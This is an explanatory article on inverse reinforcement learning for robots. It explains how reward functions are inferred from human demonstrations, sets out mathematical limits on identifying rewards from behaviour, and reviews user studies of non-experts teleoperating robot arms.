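# Why human demonstrations are hard to collect and unreliable for inferring robot reward functions

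## How a robot infers a reward function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to work out what a robot should aim for from one or more human demonstrations of a task. Each demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, either by moving or steering the robot or without it. An algorithm uses these recordings to infer a reward function, which scores how desirable each possible run of the task is, and the robot then acts to get a high score. Researchers have used IRL on robot arms, self-driving cars and route planners. The demonstrations are its weak point because arms with many joints are awkward to control, people make mistakes and differ from one another, and some people do not want a robot to act as they do.

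In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, and the algorithm tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher total. A reward function for chess is easy to write, since a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a formula ready. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the inverse problem its formal statement: given optimal behaviour, find a reward function that it optimises.

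### Why engineers do not simply write the reward

A driver trades speed against following distance, keeps away from the kerb and pedestrians, may slightly prefer the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A written reward function needs a number for each of these preferences. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. The true aim may be easy to state in English (they suggested personal happiness), but a learning algorithm needs it as a function of things the car can measure.

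People who write reward functions by hand can also get them wrong without noticing. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues describe two simulated examples in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). A robot meant to slide a block across a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for speed spun in circles instead of driving down the road.

Those examples are anecdotes, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines published reward functions for self-driving cars more systematically. It compares the scores of two drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which this could be calculated, seven score the crash higher. The paper also calculates how many kilometres per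 collision a car must average for driving to score the same as staying parked. For all nine, that distance is shorter than the estimated average for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would score as well as a parked one. Although the nine came from research papers, not from cars on public roads, and one was for a racing video game, specialists wrote them all.

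All eight research teams that described their method to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. They chose features and weights, trained, looked at what the car did, and adjusted. This tuning can fit the reward to one algorithm and one test track, with unknown effects elsewhere. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also points out that in applied projects, the engineer who writes the reward is often not the expert who knows what good performance looks like.

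Language models now draft reward functions as well. Eureka, a system from 2023, has a language model propose candidates, trains a robot on each, and returns statistics to the model for revision. According to *RDA* (2026), which presents a competing system, Eureka often produces misaligned rewards because it relies on coarse statistics and doesn't visually check the robot's behaviour. People make the same complaint about rewards tuned by hand.

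### Copying actions versus inferring aims

A robot can also learn from demonstrations without a reward function. In imitation learning, training fits a policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action) directly to what the person did. Some researchers count inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a branch of imitation learning, but here "imitation learning" means only direct copying, to keep the two distinct.

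Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference between copying and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A copying robot learns to turn right at a particular junction, but doesn't learn what to do at a junction the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot might instead infer that the expert's routes favour high speed limits and few stop signs, and plan a new route with the same properties. Copying also suffers from what the textbook calls covariate shift. A small error takes the robot into a situation slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where it makes a larger error, and so on. A reward function can also still apply when the robot's body differs from the expert's, whereas the best movement for a human arm may not be the best one for a robot's.

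The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where developers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The result is strong, but the setting was easier for IRL than robot arms are, because robot arms have no comparable supply of demonstrations. The travellers already knew how to get about and produced their demonstrations just by travelling.

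Much current work in robotics instead uses vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into motor commands. These models don't need an inferred reward, but they do need data from robots, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as expensive to collect, specific to one robot body and limited in scale. Good demonstrations are therefore hard to get for both approaches, though the difficulty of interpreting them is more particular to IRL.

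### From a demonstration to a reward function

Most methods in this field assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the robot or car passes through in one run. Speed is a feature, and so is the distance to an obstacle or the tilt of a cup. If ξ stands for a trajectory, Φ(ξ) for the list of its feature totals and w for the list of weights, then

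R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

and learning the reward function comes down to learning w. The notation is that of Palan and colleagues, who take the features as known in advance and limit the overall length of w to 1.

A perfectly rational person would always demonstrate the trajectory with the highest reward. Nobody manages that, and a method that insisted on it would soon fail. Once a demonstration is slightly off, there may be no weights under which it comes out best, except the useless choice w = 0, which scores every trajectory the same. Hence the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model:

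P(ξ | w) = exp(β w · Φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the trajectories the person could have chosen, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the person picks high-reward trajectories. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the one with the highest reward. The relative probability of two trajectories depends only on the difference in their rewards, so a trajectory whose reward is higher by d is exp(βd) times as likely as the other.

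Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the same formula differently in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the average features of a set of demonstrations. From these, the researchers chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the features require, and it has this exponential form. Economists model consumers with a closely related formula, but Rawat and Rust note a difference in interpretation. Economists attribute the apparent randomness in a person's choices to things the person sees but the observer cannot, while the Bayesian version of IRL treats it as error. The distinction matters for robots because a demonstrator may depart from the highest-scoring path by mistake or for a reason that no feature records.

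The last step is Bayes' rule. The algorithm starts with a prior P(w), which says how plausible each set of weights is before any demonstration, and multiplies in the probability of each demonstration:

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

The result is a spread of plausible reward functions, which normally narrows as demonstrations accumulate. The multiplication assumes that the demonstrations are independent given w. In practice, Z(w) is the hard part to compute, because for a robot arm it ranges over every possible motion. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) estimates it by sampling, while Palan and colleagues leave it out of their update.

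### Two drives and two rewards

Suppose there are only two ways to drive to work. In drive A, the car follows the one in front closely, and in drive B, it drives cautiously. Two features describe each drive, time saved and safety. The algorithm considers two reward functions, a hurried one that gives time saved a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, and a cautious one that reverses these weights.

| Drive | Time saved | Safety | Score under the hurried reward | Score under the cautious reward |
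|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (close-following) | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B (cautious) | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

With β = 1, a noisily rational driver picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) = 0.77 under the hurried reward, where A is ahead by 1.2, and with probability 0.23 under the cautious reward, where A is behind by 1.2. If the two rewards start at even odds, one demonstration of A raises the probability of the hurried reward to 77 per cent. Each further demonstration of A multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so after three demonstrations in total the odds are about 37 to 1, or 97 per cent.

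A demonstration of B cancels one of A, so two of A and one of B leave the probability of the hurried reward at 77 per cent. Occasional slips therefore do little damage over a long series. Deviations with no fixed direction are random errors, and they average out. A systematic error goes the same way each time, and more data make it worse. If a cautious driver uses a simulator whose brake responds so late that every run comes out as A, then by the same calculation the algorithm gives the wrong reward a probability of 97 per cent after three runs, and after ten the odds in its favour exceed 100,000 to 1.

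The conclusion also depends on β. With β = 0.1, three demonstrations of A raise the probability of the hurried reward to only 59 per cent, whereas with β = 5, one demonstration raises it above 99 per cent. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to set β beforehand, and that a wrong value can bias what the algorithm learns or waste information in the data.

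### Ways to give a demonstration

In kinesthetic teaching, the person moves the robot through the task by hand. In teleoperation, the person controls it from a distance with a keyboard, joystick, headset or second arm. How hard this is depends a good deal on the robot's degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can move. A robot arm often has six or seven. Palan and colleagues point out that many control devices have fewer, so the person cannot command every joint at once and has to use a less intuitive control scheme. In their study, people pressed keys to move the hand of a seven-degree-of-freedom arm.

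Driving is an easier case because most demonstrators have used a steering wheel and pedals for years. They don't need to know that they are demonstrating. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, used GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips held back from training, the most likely route under their model overlapped with 79 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. This is evidence that the weights on these features capture something about how taxi drivers choose routes, but it doesn't show whether passengers would want those routes.

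### What the inference takes for granted

Inferring a correct reward function from a demonstration depends on four assumptions, which can fail separately. A novice with a joystick may want the robot to do the right thing but be unable to demonstrate it. Someone who has commuted by car for twenty years can drive just as she intends, yet she might prefer a robot to drive differently.

Inferring a reward function from demonstrations assumes that the person can carry out what they intend. If they can't, the recording reflects the control device as much as the person's aim. User studies in which non-experts operate robot arms test this assumption directly, and the records of large data collections show how much time and labour usable demonstrations take.

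The standard model assumes that errors are random and has a single β, as if people attended equally to everything. Merker and colleagues give the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table, concentrates on keeping it upright, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy with the cup. If each feature i has its own βᵢ and reward weight wᵢ, the model contains only their product, βᵢwᵢ, which is near zero in both cases. More demonstrations of this kind can't distinguish the two cases, and a standard method infers a low weight, so the robot later passes too close to the laptop. Experiments that train learning algorithms on noisy and inconsistent demonstrations test how much of this error the algorithms can tolerate.

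The formulas use w both for what a person demonstrates and for what that person wants from the robot, so they assume the two are the same. Palan and colleagues cited a finding that people want self-driving cars to drive less aggressively than they do themselves. Researchers have tested the assumption with experiments in which people ride as passengers in replays of their own driving, and with road studies and surveys about the driving people want.

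Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also assumes that the features and settings are rich enough to identify the reward function. If the driver in drive A followed closely because a lorry was pressing from behind, and no feature records the lorry, the algorithm will attribute the close following to hurry. If the obstacle stood in the same place in every demonstration, the data provide little information about how much clearance the robot should give it elsewhere. Palan and colleagues observe that IRL works best with demonstrations from varied environments, which are hard to devise and costly to build for a physical robot. Researchers have tested how rewards learned without this variety perform in changed settings, and have proved mathematically that even unlimited, flawless demonstrations leave the reward function partly undetermined.

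## What mathematics says demonstrations can and cannot reveal

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If every trajectory scores zero, every way of behaving is optimal, including whatever the person demonstrated. A constant reward is therefore a formally correct answer in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but a useless one, because a robot that maximises it may do anything. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* called the general problem, that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal, degeneracy. It proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives as sharply as possible. This excludes the constant reward, but the person's own reward may not be the one that separates them most sharply. In 2026, Rawat and Rust still listed the problem among those that economics and machine learning share.

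Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every trajectory's score, or adding 5 to each, leaves their ranking unchanged. A less obvious change, which researchers call potential shaping, pays the robot for entering a state and charges it for leaving. If s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, the new reward is

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each state any value one likes and γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward counts for less if it comes one step later. Over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which the robot cannot influence.

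Reward can also move between the outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a gripper that reaches for a cup holds it half the time and drops it half the time. A reward of 1 for holding and 0 for dropping averages 0.5 per attempt, and so does the reverse. Someone who weighs actions by their average reward would use this gripper the same way under either reward. With a better gripper that holds the cup 90 per cent of the time, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1, and the two rewards favour opposite behaviour.

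Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by rescaling, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution. Unlimited demonstrations from a noisily rational person determine the reward up to these differences, so the algorithm can rank every policy correctly in the environment where the person gave them. Flawless demonstrations reveal less because they show only which behaviour is best, not how the others compare. Neither kind of demonstration guarantees a correct ranking if the gripper or the room changes.

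Watching someone act in every possible environment would resolve most of the remaining ambiguity about their reward function if they never made mistakes, but it may not be enough if they make mistakes of an unknown kind.

### Separating goals from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) assumes that the algorithm is given exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any real algorithm could have. Further demonstrations would add nothing, so any remaining doubt about the person's preferences cannot come from a shortage of data.

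The first premise is that a person's behaviour has two hidden causes, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what the person wants into what they do, and it includes all their biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

It follows that any reward R fits any behaviour π, because some planner produces π whatever the person wants. In the commuting example, drive A fits both a hurried driver who drives well and a cautious driver who always makes the wrong choice. The robot can't find a safe compromise either, because for any policy it adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

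Armstrong and Mindermann argue in four steps that a preference for simplicity doesn't help with this difficulty. Scientists face a similar one when many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simpler theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward.

1. Every explanation contains the behaviour, because running p on R gives π. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π alone.
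2. Some absurd explanations come close to that minimum. Perhaps the person wants nothing and does π by reflex. Perhaps the person wants, at each moment, precisely the action they take. Or they detest every action they take and always choose the one they detest most. Each of these adds only a line or two to a program for π.
3. Any explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, in which both the goal and the planner are reversed. A driver who wants to arrive safely and is fairly good at it becomes a driver who wants to crash and is fairly bad at it.
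4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. It has to state, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, across cultures and even with the order of the questions. Knowing π does not settle any of this.

The fourth step is a conjecture supported mostly by qualitative arguments. If it is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer, but even without it, the third step leaves a goal and its opposite about equally simple. The argument also depends on the programming language, since a contrived one could give the reasonable explanation a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like negation be short to write. That seems fair, although there is no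 agreed definition of a reasonable language.

People nevertheless infer each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. Practical IRL already uses one, because the noisily rational model assumes that people tend towards what they want. This rules out the hypothesis that the driver wants to crash. It is still an open question how weak the assumption can be.

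In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested two sets of weak assumptions. Both assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that the person is close to optimal, and the other that the experimenter knows the true reward in some of the tasks. The researchers trained a neural network to model the planning of simulated people from 8,000 demonstrations on small grid maps, then worked backwards through the network to infer the rewards. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, others were over- or underconfident, and half also chose actions with some randomness.

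| What the algorithm assumed | Average share of the maximum reward obtained |
|---|---|
| People are flawless | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| People are close to optimal, biases learned | 86.4% |
| Some true rewards known, biases learned | 89.5% |
| Biases learned, without the near-optimal starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the mirror-image argument. The other rows show that modest assumptions make some inference possible, but the learned network is imprecise. With flawless demonstrators, it obtained 86.9 per cent of the maximum, while an exact planning algorithm obtained 98.1 per cent. This imprecision lost about as much as learning the biases gained. Better networks would reduce the loss, but the demonstrators were all simulated and the maps were simple.

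### Random and systematic error

Assuming that people tend towards what they want still leaves room for error, and the kind of error decides whether more data help. In the commuting example with β = 1, the natural logarithm of the odds of the hurried reward (the log-odds) rises by 1.2 with each run of drive A and falls by 1.2 with each run of drive B. If a person who wants B drives A in a share q of runs, the average change per run is

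1.2q − 1.2(1 − q) = 1.2(2q − 1)

Under the noisily rational model, a cautious driver produces A in 23 per cent of runs. At that rate, the log-odds of the wrong reward fall by about 0.65 per run on average, so more data correct early errors. After ten typical runs, the algorithm gives the cautious reward a probability of about 99.8 per cent.

If the same person drives A in 80 per cent of runs, because of a late brake or a habit, each run adds an average of 0.72 to the log-odds of the hurried reward, which is the wrong one. After ten runs, eight of A and two of B, the hurried reward has a probability of over 99.9 per cent. After twenty runs in the same proportion, the odds in its favour are nearly 1.8 million to 1.

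The sign changes when q is one half. Random errors alone can raise q towards one half but not past it, because a person who chose by coin toss would drive A half the time. Only a bias towards A can raise it further. A person who drives A in 40 per cent of runs makes many errors, but the log-odds still move the right way, by 0.24 per run.

Systematic error below one half also distorts the inferred reward when the algorithm considers every weight w on time saved, with 1 − w on safety, instead of only two candidate rewards. With unlimited data, it settles on the w that predicts the observed share of A. For the driver with q = 0.4, that is w = 0.40, which correctly favours the cautious drive but is twice the true weight of 0.2. With q = 0.8, it is w = 0.85. A robot with w = 0.40 would choose correctly between these two drives but might choose wrongly between two others.

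A theorem from Skalse and Abate extends the one-half rule to tasks with many steps and many possible actions. With unlimited data, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality finds the right optimal behaviour if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than any other. With two actions, that means more than half the time, but with fifty it could be 5 per cent, so long as every other action is rarer. A single junction where the person usually takes a worse action out of habit is enough to void the guarantee. For the algorithm to rank all behaviours correctly as well, its model of the person must be right about everything except the value of β.

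A wrong β does little harm because the model contains only the product of β and the reward. If the person is half as reliable as the algorithm assumes, the inferred reward is half as large but ranks everything as before. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such a person as following a rescaled reward. Its bound on how far the person then appears to fall short is proportional to (β of the person / β assumed − 1)², so a mismatch of 10 per cent contributes a factor of only 0.01.

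The theorem doesn't contradict the warning that a wrong β biases learning, because it assumes unlimited data, a reward that can change in scale and a single β for everything. With three demonstrations, β determines how much each one counts. If people attend closely to the cup and hardly at all to the laptop, as in the example from Merker and colleagues, no single rescaling corrects the weights.

The calculation also assumes that the person's behaviour doesn't change between the first run and the last. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error assume a fixed policy, whereas a novice improves. If someone drives A in eight of the first ten runs and two of the next ten, the two halves cancel and the algorithm returns to even odds, although anyone who knew the order would trust the later runs.

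### How wrong the model of the person can be

Assuming that people are flawless is the most fragile choice. Skalse and Abate proved that this model is not robust to any deviation from it. When Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were noisily rational but had no other bias, an algorithm that assumed they were flawless obtained 8.5 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 90.7 per cent for one that allowed for noise.

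Every standard model also needs a discount rate and a description of what each action leads to, called the dynamics. Skalse and Abate found that if either is wrong, the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to give the right optimal behaviour. That result required an exact match, so it left open whether a slightly wrong discount rate might produce only a slightly wrong reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error. They used a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. At 0.5, the two are nearly unrelated. Even a tiny error in the discount rate or the dynamics makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

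For example, suppose the gripper holds the cup in 51 per cent of attempts but the algorithm assumes 50. Under that assumption, adding 1,000 points for holding the cup and subtracting 1,000 for dropping it leaves the average reward unchanged, so the data cannot rule out a reward with this addition. In reality the addition is worth an average of 20 points per attempt, which may outweigh everything else the person cares about. If 1,000,000 points were added or subtracted instead, an even smaller error in the assumed probability would have the same effect. A wrong discount rate causes the same problem through potential shaping, because the points for entering and leaving a state no longer cancel.

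The 2024 paper's second negative result concerns behaviour that differs slightly, for any reason, from what the model predicts. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the noisily rational one, some pairs of almost opposite rewards produce almost identical behaviour. Such pairs exist where the rewards only slightly favour one option over another. If two people barely care which drive they get, but one leans towards A and the other towards B, both choose nearly at random, and a tiny disturbance makes one look like the other.

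If people behave nearly at random because they are indifferent to the outcome, a mistake in the inferred reward does them little harm. The distance measure doesn't reflect this because it rescales every reward to the same size. But someone who cares a great deal about the outcome will also behave nearly at random if they have poor control of the robot. The theorem is therefore more of a concern for novices using a joystick than for commuters.

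Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began by proving a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the person, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as one likes and for whom each recorded action is the most likely one, but whose reward the algorithm infers with more than half the largest possible squared error.

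The construction is contrived. In the example, a person demonstrates by picking one number between 0 and 1. This hypothetical person matches the model except in a band around that number, where for a few extreme rewards the person's probability is a billion times higher than the model's. The band is so narrow that the overall difference between them stays small. Real people have no reason to be biased towards exactly the actions that end up in the recording.

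For the benign case, let θ* be the true reward weights and θ̃ the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues proved that

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

where the divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (the KL divergence), averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound. The result requires a single best-fitting reward and a condition called strong log-concavity, whose strength is the constant c. Roughly, once a growing reward weight has made an action less attractive, further growth must not make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition.

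They also bound the divergence for particular biases, including a person who discounts the future too steeply. These bounds can be too loose to rule out much. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.989, their formula gives a bound of about 90.

In their simulations, however, the reward error grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of human behaviour. They simulated people who misjudged the dynamics, were short-sighted or had not finished learning, using three grid maps and a spacecraft-landing game. They then recorded ten real people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy, the inferred location of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

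One pair of researchers proved that a tiny error in the discount rate can ruin the inference, while Hong and colleagues proved that a tiny error does little harm. Both theorems can hold because they allow different sets of rewards. The first kind of proof needs two rewards that are indistinguishable under the assumed model, and Hong and colleagues exclude such pairs by assuming a single best fit. In their experiments, the unknown reward was one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so such pairs were unlikely.

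Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best fit. They also criticise the squared distance between weights, since a very small reward and its negative are close by that measure but lead to opposite behaviour. They accept that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set. A robot arm with five or six well-chosen features lies between the two cases. Using fewer features reduces ambiguity but makes it more likely that the person cares about something the features omit.

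### Errors that help

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a person who errs in a known way can reveal more than one who doesn't err. In the commuting example, a flawless driver always takes A whether the weight on time saved is 0.6 or 0.9, so the driver's choices can't distinguish the two weights. A noisily rational driver with β = 1 takes A in 60 per cent of runs at the first weight and 83 per cent at the second, so a long enough record distinguishes them. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems noisily rational behaviour identifies the reward completely, even though flawless behaviour carries no information about it.

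The same happened in a driving simulation where a car had to merge into traffic. The simulated driver had one of four rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the demonstrations gave almost no information about the reward (0.004 on a scale where 1.39 would identify it). A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. This raised the information to 0.70, about half of what was needed.

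All this depends on knowing the error. Suppose an engineer has measured the late brake and knows that it turns 80 per cent of a cautious driver's runs into A, and 98 per cent of a hurried driver's. A cautious driver is then ten times as likely as a hurried one to produce a B, while each A is only weak evidence. Under this model of the driver, the same ten runs that led to over 99.9 per cent confidence in the hurried reward give the cautious one a probability of about 95 per cent.

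When Chan and colleagues instead assumed that people with other biases were noisily rational, the results were sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the starting probabilities. In many of their tests, though, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did an algorithm that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

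These results come from simulated people because researchers can measure the error in an inferred reward only if they know the true one, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. Researchers can simulate the person or assign the goal, as in the landing game, but neither kind of experiment can establish which biases people have when they operate a robot, or how large those biases are.

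### Recovering the reward without a good demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, which uses no probability model. The algorithm requires only an upper limit, εₖ, on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible score. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within their limit.

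In the commuting example, one driver puts a weight of 0.2 on time saved and so wants B, but drives A in 80 per cent of runs. This driver loses an average of 0.96 points per run compared with always driving B. If the limit on this loss is set at 1 point, the possible weights run from about 0.19 to 1, a range that includes both the true weight and the hurried reward. Adding a second driver with the same aims, who takes A in only 10 per cent of runs and loses at most 0.12 points, shrinks the range to between 0.2 and about 0.53, which excludes the hurried reward. The first driver's systematic error does not exclude the true weight, because the limit allows for it.

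Kim and colleagues proved that adding demonstrators can shrink the set of surviving rewards but never enlarge it. They also give two guarantees about how far truly optimal behaviour falls short under the worst surviving reward. The first is that this shortfall is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and the demonstrators' limits are tight.

The second guarantee holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator must show that it is wrong. That demonstrator must fall short of optimal behaviour by almost exactly the declared limit, and the shortfall must grow as the reward moves towards the wrong one. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

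Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of behaviour optimal under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method of the kind Ziebart and colleagues introduced, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high reward to what demonstrators do often, and most of them took the long way round most of the time. Kim and colleagues also constructed datasets on which their first guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight, while this method and another that learns from ranked demonstrations keep a fixed error.

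The proof assumes that the limits are correct and that everyone pursues the same reward. In the example, a limit of 0.4 for the first driver would have excluded every weight below 0.375, including the correct one, and no later demonstrator could have restored it. Very generous limits avoid this error but rule out little. The limits are also normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because no one can tell from the recordings alone how far a person falls short of what they want.

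The method also does not remove the ambiguity that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described. A constant reward satisfies every limit, because nobody falls short under it. To get a usable reward, Kim and colleagues choose, from the rewards that satisfy the limits, the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out tests, which requires another way to judge whether the robot is doing well.

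## User studies of non-experts controlling robot arms

Researchers study which errors people make by asking volunteers to do a task with a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or winding a cable round a fixture. Since the experimenter sets the goal, a bad demonstration usually means the person had trouble controlling the arm. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot three tasks. Most failures were handling errors, such as slipped grasps and misaligned probes, rather than misunderstandings of the task.

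A study can measure how easy people find a device, how good the recorded motion is, or how well a robot performs after training on the recordings. Researchers often measure one or two of these and assume the rest follow, although the same devices can rank differently on each.

### Why a joystick and an arm do not match

Placing a robot's hand means controlling its position along three axes and its rotation about three more, and the gripper adds a seventh control. A joystick handles only two or three of these at once, so designers divide them into modes. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) studied an arm made for people who use wheelchairs. Its joystick moves the hand in one mode, turns the wrist in another and works the fingers in a third, and the user presses buttons to change mode. *Learning Latent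 Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) explains that with a two-axis joystick, one mode may cover only horizontal movement and another only height and rotation about the vertical axis. Pouring water requires moving the hand along an arc while tilting the wrist, so the user has to make the motion in short pieces, switching modes between them. One participant in the 2016 study remarked that "circular motion is hard."

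Some devices control all six directions at once. A SpaceMouse, or 3D mouse, is a knob that the user pushes and twists to set the speed of the robot's hand. With a virtual-reality (VR) controller, the robot's hand follows the user's hand. Neither device needs separate modes for position and rotation, but the user still has to think in the robot's frame of reference. The robot's left is on the right of someone who sits facing it, and after the robot's wrist has turned, the same twist of the knob can produce a rotation that looks quite different. In *Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026), participants said they struggled to work out which input would produce the rotation they wanted.

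Most devices also give no sense of touch. If the arm stops, the operator can't feel whether it has hit something or a joint has reached its limit. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, asked people to pick up a glass and turn it upside down, which took the arm close to its joint limits. Participants' paths largely overlapped when they guided the arm by hand but spread widely when they used a VR controller or SpaceMouse, even though this comparison included only participants who considered themselves experts.

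Delay also makes control harder, because an error may have grown by the time the operator corrects it. *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid robot whose operator watches it directly rather than through a headset, where streamed camera images arrive late and can make people dizzy.

### Mode switching changes the path

In a study by Herlant and colleagues, six able-bodied people used the arm to dial a phone number, pour water and unscrew a jar, and spent 17.4 per cent of their time changing modes. This figure counts every pause of the joystick around a change, so it may include some planning of the next movement. Over about half an hour, participants changed mode more than 100 times on average and did not get significantly faster at it. Three people who used such an arm every day told the researchers in interviews that basic tasks such as eating took too many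 movements, so they often left these tasks to their carers. One had used the arm for more than three years and still found it hard.

In a second experiment, 15 people recruited online steered a dot to a goal on a screen. They could move it only horizontally in one mode and only vertically in the other. Five of them had a map with a diagonal tunnel through an obstacle. When mode changes were instant, nearly all of these five took the tunnel. When each change took one or two seconds, some took a longer route around the obstacle that needed fewer changes.

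This matters for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because the device has changed which path the person chooses. Suppose the tunnel requires 10 seconds of movement and six mode changes, and the detour requires 14 seconds and two changes. If mode changes took no time, someone in a hurry would save 4 seconds by taking the tunnel. But if each change takes 2 seconds, the tunnel takes 22 seconds and the detour 18, so the same person takes the detour every time. An algorithm with features for path length and clearance, but none for mode changes, will make the systematic error of inferring that this person likes to keep well away from obstacles.

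Li and colleagues represent the control device's effect on demonstrations as a function φ, which maps the person's intended behaviour to the recorded actions. A joystick, for example, makes straight lines easy. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, φ is part of the planner. The standard noisily rational model has no such function.

### Guiding the arm by hand

In kinesthetic teaching, the person moves the arm by hand, so they have no control device to learn. The motors carry the arm's weight, and the person feels contact and joint limits directly. Li and colleagues' 12 participants practised for less time before feeling ready than they did with the other devices, and they found kinesthetic teaching less mentally demanding and less frustrating. They also found it the most physically demanding, because they still had to push the arm into place.

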